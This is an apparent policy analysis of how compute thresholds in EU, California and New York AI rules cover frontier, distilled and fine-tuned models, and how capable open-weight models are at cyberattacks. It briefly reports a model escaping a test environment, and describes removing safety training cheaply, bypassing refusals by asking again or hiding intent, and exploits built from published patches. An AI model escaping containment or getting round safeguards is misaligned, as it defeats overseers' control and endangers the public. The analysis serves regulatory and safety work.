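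Even if Anthropic's accusations are true, they don't show arbitrage around a compute threshold. Opening fraudulent accounts isn't lawful avoidance, and the desire to catch up with Claude is enough to explain it. The leading companies have responded by restricting access to their models' answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes this and the new chip rule as together restricting methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

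### Outside a rule without trying

Cunningham notes that Western commentators have called Moonshot's Kimi K3 a frontier-class model, but it used about a quarter of the compute at California's 10^26 threshold. SB 53 therefore didn't require Moonshot to publish a transparency report on the model, or to report its escape from a test environment in August. Moonshot did nothing to avoid these requirements. Lawmakers took the threshold from a 2023 order, and Moonshot, which was short of chips, then found ways to reach similar abilities with less compute.

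The public is left with a capable model whose developer has no legal duty to disclose how it was tested, just as if Moonshot had planned it. Regulators should therefore care about such cases even though they aren't arbitrage, but the remedies are different. Larger fines, rewards for whistleblowers and rules against splitting up a company deter avoidance, so they won't affect a developer that isn't avoiding anything. A test based on why a developer chose a model's size would let K3 through. New York's deleted clause on distilled models would have worked better, because it applied whatever the developer's motive. But it covered only models distilled from a frontier model, and Ball and Bakker think distillation doesn't account for K3.

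A regulator can instead change the threshold or assess capability directly, and the Commission was considering both in spring 2025. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' publication (*EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*), that many models were probably already above the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that developers could also reach frontier capabilities with less compute. Raising the threshold would address the first problem but worsen the second, so no single number can fix both. Regnier wanted to add benchmarks and other indicators of capability, and said the AI Office can already designate models on that basis. The law firm thought it highly likely that the office would consider designating a widely used app like DeepSeek whether or not it met the threshold.

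That power lets the EU cover V4-Pro without establishing whether the total was 9.7 × 10^24 or 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. California has no equivalent power to cover K3.

### Plenty of money, little revenue

SB 53's revenue test hasn't yet affected any of these five developers, because none appears to have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. MiniMax and Z.ai had revenue far below $500 million when they went public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral are private, so their revenue is harder to establish.

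Moonshot could be the first of them for which the revenue test matters. Its latest funding round raised $3.5 billion, seven times the revenue threshold, but investment isn't revenue. By the calculation above, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $250 million. Cunningham estimates that the final run may be a fifth or less of a model's total compute, so a whole programme might cost $1.25 billion or more. The funding round could pay for two such programmes if Moonshot could get the chips. California's threshold is only about four times K3's compute, and Moonshot increased its compute eightfold last time. Its next model, K4, may not arrive until mid-2027. If K4 crosses the threshold and Moonshot's 2026 revenue was below $500 million, the company would avoid California's stricter duties.

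Open-weight release makes the revenue test less accurate, too. Other companies can download a model like K3.1 Pro and run it on their own machines, and what they earn from it is their revenue, not Moonshot's. A model could therefore be used worldwide while its developer's revenue stayed under $500 million.

There is no sign that any developer has held revenue down on purpose. Moonshot is discussing another funding round, at a $50 billion valuation, before a stock-market listing. A company seeking investors wants its sales to look as high as possible.

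The spending test in the federal FRONTIER Act might not cover the smaller companies either. At the rates in their listing documents, MiniMax would spend $423 million on research compute in three years and Z.ai would spend $648 million, both below the $1 billion threshold for the bill's middle tier. Salaries and other costs would add to those totals, but either company could probably train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and still have to file only the basic reports.

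## Can companies that build on other firms' models escape the rules?

Companies that build on other firms' models can mostly escape the rules, and lawmakers largely intended this. A derivative builder (a company or person who modifies someone else's model) may spend a few thousand dollars on a model that cost its developer tens of millions. Duties designed for the developer would make most projects of that size unworkable. But a little training can also change what a model will do, and the rules distinguish between modifications mainly by how much compute they use.

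### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider". It allows for someone else fine-tuning the model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when that person becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* of 18 July 2025, a modifier becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification indicates such a change.

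The European Commission chose a share of the original training compute rather than a fixed number because training a larger model on the same extra text takes more compute. At six operations per parameter per token, the number of parameters cancels out of the ratio, so a third of the original compute covers about a third as much text as the developer used.

Some developers don't publish how much compute they used to train a model. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the figure uses a third of a legal threshold as the limit instead. For a systemic-risk model, that is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24. For any other model, it is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the 10^23 above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose. Claiming not to know the figure rarely helps, because the fallback is normally the stricter limit. If a model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a modifier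 who knows this can use up to 2 × 10^24, sixty times the fallback.

A modifier who passes the limit on an ordinary model must document the changes, publish a summary of the new training data and have a copyright policy for it. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one counts as one too, and the modifier takes on the full safety duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers will become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

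The rule leaves some odd gaps. DeepSeek V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training, just under the EU's threshold. Another company could add 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a third, and produce a model with a total of 1.27 × 10^25. That is over the threshold, but the company wouldn't be a provider, and DeepSeek's own model would still be under. The guidelines also don't say what happens when several companies modify a model in turn. If three of them each add 30% of the original compute, the total nearly doubles without anyone passing a third. (A developer can't use this route by hiring the other companies, because work done on its behalf counts as its own.)

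Reinforcement learning creates another gap. When the original model isn't a systemic-risk model, the guidelines define training compute as the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. This definition appears to leave out the compute a model uses to generate practice attempts, which can be most of the total.

The Commission can close some of these gaps without changing the rule. The one-third criterion is only indicative, so a smaller modification could still count if it changed the model significantly, and the Commission can designate a model whatever its compute. A company can also become the provider without modifying the model, if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the company brings the model into the EU inside its own product. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

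### Whose compute counts in California

California's SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. New York's law copied this wording. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's note on the New York law, points out that this later training could push a model over 10^26 FLOP even if its pre-training did not. It advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them.

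The law is less clear on this than it should be. Suppose a start-up takes a model that another company trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and trains it with 2 × 10^25 more. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", which the law, in AGORA's copy, defines as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the frontier-model test. If only the start-up's own 2 × 10^25 counts, it is not a frontier developer, and nobody has to report on the model.

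The lenient reading is more plausible, though a stricter one is possible. The frontier-model test includes the original training run, so the start-up might inherit that compute. But then anyone who spent $200 fine-tuning a model above 10^26 FLOP would become a frontier developer and have to publish a transparency report by the time they shared it. That fits poorly with the legislature's statement in the same law that it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The legislature also acknowledges that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that California may then need another law.

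New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same definitions, but in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a "person" also includes a group of persons acting in concert. SB 53's list of definitions has no such phrase. In New York, companies that divided a training run between them to stay under 10^26 FLOP would therefore risk having their compute added together.

Both states otherwise place the duties on the original developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul accepted in her signing memo that a developer might know little about an incident it reports if an unaffiliated company had modified the model. The federal FRONTIER Act would apply earlier, when a company makes modification possible, and would put the work on that company. The U.S. House bill lists releasing a model's weights, or newly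 letting customers fine-tune it, as examples of a "substantial modification" that can require a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk.

### New York's distillation clause

The version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 explicitly covered one type of derivative, models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) sets out the act's definition, which required the distilled model to be smaller than the original but have similar or equivalent capabilities. The March 2026 amendment removed the clause, so a distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if its own total compute passes 10^26 FLOP.

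The clause would have covered few derivative builders. The Centre for the Governance of AI puts the price of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million, so the $5 million threshold corresponds to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly twice what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. The teacher also had to be a frontier model, trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost of more than $100 million. Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models took less compute than that, so a student model trained on their answers would not have been covered. The act's duties also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models.

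A leading developer that trained a large teacher model, kept it private and sold a distilled student model would have met all of those conditions. Removing the clause mainly reopened this way of avoiding the rules, which a company can use on its own.

California had also considered stricter rules for modified models in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos explain that smaller modifications would have fallen into a separate class of "covered model derivatives". According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill's definition of post-training modification included removing safeguards against hazardous misuse. SB 53 refers only to "material modifications".

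### How much fine-tuning would reach a trigger?

Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because Meta published its compute, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights. A modifier becomes responsible for the model at a third of that, about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold for an entire model. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a trigger less than half as high, 15%, but theirs is for determining when fine-tuning should count towards a model's total compute.

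The table converts each trigger into extra training text and cost, using six operations per parameter per token and $7 million for 10^25 FLOP.

| Trigger for Llama 3.1 405B | Extra compute (FLOP) | Extra text (tokens) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fallback, if Meta's figure were unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.4 trillion | $2.3 million |
| Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% | 5.7 × 10^24 | 2.3 trillion | $4 million |
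| EU one-third rule | 1.3 × 10^25 | 5.2 trillion | $9 million |
| Enough to bring the total to 10^26 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 26 trillion | $43 million |

Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near these amounts. In 2024 the American start-up Nous Research fine-tuned this same model into Hermes 3, on a dataset of about 390 million tokens, according to its *Hermes 3 Technical Report*. Even if the company ran through the data four times, the total would be

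6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (3.9 × 10^8) × 4 ≈ 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP

or 0.01% of the original compute. Nous could have done more than three thousand times as much before reaching the EU's limit. Pistillo and Villalobos plot three older families of fine-tuned models, called Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, and all of them used less than 10% of the original compute. A 15% trigger would have missed them as well.

The 15% figure at least rests on an estimate of when fine-tuning measurably improves a model in general. The Commission bases its one-third figure on an "expectation" that a modification of that size will change a model significantly, and cites no experiment. In its questions and answers on the Act, it also says that few modifications currently meet the criterion and that the rule is "primarily forward-looking".

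### What derivative builders have done

DeepSeek builds on other firms' models as well as developing its own. Alongside R1, it released six smaller models fine-tuned from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The largest was a Llama with 70 billion parameters. If an example averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through the set twice, fine-tuning that model took about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Training Llama 3 70B, an earlier model of the same size, took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so DeepSeek added only around 0.05% to the original training compute. Many small builders have since fine-tuned models on R1's published answers, and a rule based on compute would need an extremely low threshold to cover them.

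Other builders remove safeguards from open-weight models. Hugging Face hosts many of these modified models, advertised as "uncensored" because they refuse fewer requests or none. Their makers seldom report how much compute they used, but removing safeguards can take very little. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. At the price used above, $200 buys about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. That is 0.2% of the compute used to train the original model, and the EU's limit would be roughly 180 times higher.

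Cursor, an American company that makes a popular AI programming tool, is the main exception. In March 2026 it released a coding model called Composer 2 without naming the model it was built on. After a user spotted a reference to Kimi in the model's identifier, Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, wrote on X that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the final model's compute.

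If that is right, Cursor added three times the original compute, which is nine times the EU's limit. Moonshot had made Kimi K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens, which brings the base model's compute to roughly 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Cursor would then have added about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of about 2.4 × 10^25. Composer 2 therefore probably passed the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models, although Kimi K2.5 had not.

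| Modified model | Compute of the original (FLOP) | Compute added (FLOP) | Added share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^21 at most | 0.01% |
| R1 distilled into a 70-billion-parameter Llama | About 6.3 × 10^24 | About 3.4 × 10^21 | 0.05% |
| BadLlama | About 1.6 × 10^23 | About 3 × 10^20 | 0.2% |
| Composer 2 | About 5.9 × 10^24 | About 1.8 × 10^25 | 300% |

Robinson gave his fraction in a social media remark and didn't say what he counted. Cursor relied heavily on reinforcement learning, and if practice attempts used most of its compute, the compute that directly updated the parameters could conceivably be less than a third of K2.5's total. Cursor might also argue that a coding model isn't general-purpose. The question doesn't arise in California, because 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP is about a quarter of the threshold there.

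No derivative builder is publicly known to have limited its training to avoid a rule. Most have little reason to, since they would have to train hundreds or thousands of times longer before any rule applied. Cursor was one of the few companies for which the EU's one-third rule could have mattered, and it volunteered a figure that suggests it far exceeded that limit. Robinson wanted to show that Composer 2 was more than a relabelled Kimi, so Cursor had a commercial incentive to make the modification sound large. A company worried about the rule would have kept quiet or claimed that the modification was small.

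Cursor's silence about which model it built on is more worrying than how much compute it used. A regulator can't calculate a third of the original model's compute without knowing which model it was.

### Is the original developer's assessment enough?

This gap in the rules exempts more models than any other, because it covers nearly every modified model. The usual reply is that the original developer has already assessed the model, so reassessing it after each small change would add little. The Commission's reasoning relies on a similar assumption. It makes companies responsible for large modifications because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how so much extra training will change the risks, which implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes.

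That reply works well when a covered developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers fine-tune the model there. The developer can inspect the training data, test the result and cut off customers who misuse the model. The guidelines reflect this by treating control of the weights as a possible factor in deciding who made the modification. The reply is also partly right for open-weight models above the EU's threshold. The Commission doesn't accept a developer's safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, so a proper assessment should consider what the model could do if somebody removed them.

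A company that builds on another firm's model can't rely on the original developer's risk assessment if that developer had no duty to do one. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek R1 both appear to have been under the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A company that lightly fine-tunes either one starts with a model that required no risk assessment and has no duty to do one itself. Even above the threshold, the assessment may not be due yet, because models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission says this extra time may also cover versions released now, because it treats later versions that a developer makes from the same pre-training run as the same model. Llama 3.1 405B is well over the threshold, but a company building on it today can't assume that Meta has done the work the Act will eventually require.

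The reply is also weak when a modification adds a dangerous ability. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which somewhat weakened the model's hacking skills, and a builder might restore some of them by training it on similar data. Under the one-third rule, that builder would ordinarily become responsible only after at least 8 × 10^24 FLOP of further training, a third of K3's estimated pre-training compute. The large gains from small amounts of mathematical fine-tuning suggest that adding a specialised skill could take far less compute.

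Removing a safeguard is the clearest failure, because it takes little compute and directly undoes the original developer's work. A developer may have judged a model safe to release partly because it refuses dangerous requests, and that judgement no longer applies to the modified model once someone removes the refusals. The original developer can foresee this risk and count it against releasing the weights, but it can't recall copies already downloaded.

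Little of this is regulatory arbitrage. People who remove a model's refusals do so because they want a model that doesn't refuse, and they would do it even if no threshold existed. Lowering the EU's limit from a third to 15%, or even to 1%, would cover more companies like Cursor but not the most worrying modifications, which take the least compute. The guidelines' underlying test, whether a change significantly affects systemic risk, could cover those modifications at any level of compute. But the Act applies to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so it may not cover an anonymous hobbyist who uploads one for free.

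## How much harm could the gaps allow, and is the risk growing?

A gap in the rules matters only if a model that falls into it could do serious damage. Most of the evidence concerns open-weight models, because governments and independent testers can download and run them without the developer's help. Not all of these models are exempt. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is probably over the EU's threshold but well under the American one, and DeepSeek V4-Pro is on the borderline of the EU's.

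### How far behind the frontier are they?

On general benchmarks, the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed model on sale. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this lag by finding when a closed model first reached each open model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest open-weight score, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out.

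Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. It has 55 billion active parameters, so its pre-training would have needed about 300 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. That is roughly nine times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, so Ergo is almost certainly under the threshold too.

Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. It also found that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but this estimate extrapolates two fitted curves, and Mozilla promotes open AI.

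These figures may make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model for tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. A US government test found a similar discrepancy. Z.ai had placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 model between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test.

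Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

### What can they do in a cyberattack?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several of these models, and its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In one, a model gets five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which range from beginner level to work for people with more than ten years' experience. In the other, it attacks "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours.

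GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the network. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

Kimi K3 got further into the same network, according to a joint British and American evaluation, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Over ten attempts, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack once, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven attempts out of ten. The testers also asked K3 to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41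 flaws on average.

The network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberate way in. K3's one success therefore shows that it can take over a small, badly defended network if somebody gives it initial access. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar limits. K3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2 on a set of long attack challenges but had no confirmed successes on a harder set.

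More recent models are more worrying. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but hadn't yet delivered to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of compute each. Once a victim opened a web page, the attacker could read files and steal saved passwords. Firefox has about 200 million users, so such an attack could conceivably cause the $1 billion of damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. To do that much damage, the attacker would have to draw enough people to the page before their browsers updated, which the experiment didn't test.

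In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI reports that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concludes that openly available models have become better at attacking networks, but still lag closed models by about as much as before.

### Is there similar evidence for biology?

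The public evidence on biological misuse is much thinner. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biological questions, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested. But CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct, so the test provides little evidence about whether GLM-5.2 could help a novice make a weapon.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports results from the non-profit SaferAI that put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biological as well as cyber tasks.

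A comparison with OpenAI's models also gives some reason for concern. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. OpenAI had already turned on biological safeguards for the earlier GPT-5 as a precaution. General ability isn't the same as skill with pathogens, but a company as cautious as OpenAI would probably have wanted strong biological safeguards for GLM-5.2 before releasing its weights.

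### Does the head start make a trailing model safe?

Some people argue that a model several months behind the frontier adds little danger. By the time it appears, a leading developer has tested a stronger model, the public knows what such models can do, and defenders have used the stronger model to prepare.

This happened to some extent in 2026. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months later. Its users could no longer exploit any flaw that the defenders had already fixed, if the fix had reached the people running the software.

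Polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This is mildly reassuring, but GLM-5.3 had been out for only a few weeks by the second poll. A survey of individuals could also miss an attack on a hospital or a power company, and a lack of small incidents is weak evidence about the chance of a very large one.

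The head start helps only if defenders can use it. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but its customers may take months to install the fix. The Firefox experiment shows that publishing a fix can itself help an attacker who has a capable model. A few months' warning helps much less in biology, because protecting a population against a new pathogen is harder than updating software.

Differences in safeguards also weaken the argument. A closed model that could help with an attack may refuse, and its developer can watch for misuse and ban the user. Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the test, and never worked on the protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and so has an interest in that comparison, but government testers found similar weaknesses in other open models. K3's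 safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack in the joint evaluation, and AISI got round V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without stating a harmful purpose. SaferAI reported no refusals on its own cyber and biology tasks. An attacker can avoid refusals by leaving out the motive, or by modifying a downloaded copy of the model so that it no longer refuses.

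A trailing model can also be cheaper to misuse. At advertised prices, one full-length attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could make 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. That matters to criminals who attack many poorly protected targets and need only a few attacks to succeed.

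Once people have copied an open model's weights, nobody can recall them. If researchers discover a year after release that a closed model can help make a weapon, its developer can add a safeguard or withdraw the model. Copies of an open model would keep that ability permanently. Open models with advanced abilities are also becoming easier to run in private. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain and their closest allies have already accepted that they can't confine these abilities to well-meaning users.

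A dangerous ability stays dangerous after more capable models appear, unless defenders use those models to block that particular route to harm. Open weights help defenders too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, so more capable open models don't automatically favour attackers. In cybersecurity, which side benefits more depends largely on who acts faster.

### Would the missing duties have prevented harm?

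A dangerous model outside the rules makes the gap serious only if the rules would have helped. California's rules would probably have added little in the case of Kimi K3. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026, and the British and American governments published their assessment a week later, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. They reported that K3 could build attacks and that its safeguards didn't prevent this. A transparency report under SB 53 might have disclosed this earlier, but the law wouldn't have stopped the release.

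The EU's duties go further because they require the developer of a systemic-risk model to reduce the risks it finds. A developer that took this duty seriously might have strengthened the safeguards or kept the weights private. The European gap therefore matters more for a model such as V4-Pro, although V4-Pro performed worse than GLM-5.2 and K3 in the attack tests.

### How many models will the thresholds cover?

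In April 2025, only two public models seemed to have passed 10^26 FLOP, and about 30 had passed 10^25. Two forecasts from that spring predicted these numbers would rise quickly. Both forecasts include all models above a threshold, not just those a particular law would cover.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81, and 103 to 306 above 10^25. They began with the total computing power used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 30% to 40% would go into training models for release. They then estimated the size of the largest training run and divided the rest among smaller runs as developers had done between 2017 and 2023.

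In those years, each tenfold band of model size received about ten times as much total compute as the band below it, so each band held roughly the same number of models. As the largest runs grow, more of these bands lie above a fixed threshold, so the number of models newly covered each year keeps rising.

Epoch AI forecast that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. It used trends in spending, chip prices and the length of training runs to project that the largest run would grow 4.6-fold a year. It also assumed that developers would release 18% more notable models each year, and it estimated each model's compute from the historical pattern. With slower investment, the forecast for 2027 was about 10 models, and with faster investment it was about 80. The two forecasts mostly agree, but they rely on the same database,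 so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

Epoch expected about 10 models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, but the public estimates for 2025 place only Grok 3 and Grok 4 above that level with any confidence. GPT-4.5 is probably above it too, and Claude Opus 4 may be. Developers' secrecy could explain much of the difference.

Developers' choices probably explain some of it too. Both forecasts assume that leading developers spread their compute over models much as they did in the past. But better post-training let OpenAI make GPT-5 smaller than GPT-4.5, and Anthropic kept most of its 2026 models under 10^26. These choices make 10 models by the start of 2027 more believable than 30, though Google, Meta or xAI could change that by training many large models in one year, without outsiders knowing.

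### How quickly does a capability fall below a threshold?

Growth in compute brings more models over a fixed threshold, while better methods let developers build a given capability with less compute. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor r each year, a tenfold drop takes

years = ln(10) ÷ ln(r)

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3 = 2.303 ÷ 1.099). A capability that needs 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026 would need 10^26 by early 2029 and 10^25 about two years after that.

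Comparing Kimi K3 with Grok 3 gives a rough check on that rate. K3 came out 17 months later and took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train, a nineteenth of Grok 3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26. Raschka's method puts K3 only 95 days behind the frontier when its weights came out, so it was also the better model. The compute needed for Grok 3's level of ability had therefore fallen at least nineteenfold in 17 months, or about eightfold a year. If post-training doubled K3's total, the fall is about fivefold a year. One pair of models can't establish a trend, and xAI may have used its chips less efficiently than others could have.

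The table compares this with other estimates.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the figure comes from | Time for a tenfold drop |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the International AI Safety Report's range | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | Typical estimates for pre-training | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | High end of the International AI Safety Report's range | 1.3 years |
| 8-fold | Grok 3 compared with Kimi K3 | 1.1 years |
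| 16-fold | MIRI's median for developers catching up | 10 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average | 7 months |

The faster rates matter more here because they describe developers that are catching up. Even if the compute needed fell eightfold a year, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take less than 10^26 by early 2028.

Both effects can continue together, so a developer's models can become more dangerous in absolute terms even as the developer looks less important in any ranking. Suppose that each year the largest runs use five times as much compute and training methods become three times as efficient. A developer that always stops just under 10^26 FLOP would fall another factor of five behind the largest runs in compute each year, but its newest model would match one that needed three times as much compute the year before.

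A threshold that moves with the frontier would make supervision easier but wouldn't solve this problem. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run. They expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which a small regulator could manage. But if the largest run has reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^26. K3 would be even further below it, and each year the rule would exempt models trained with better methods and several times as much compute as the year before.
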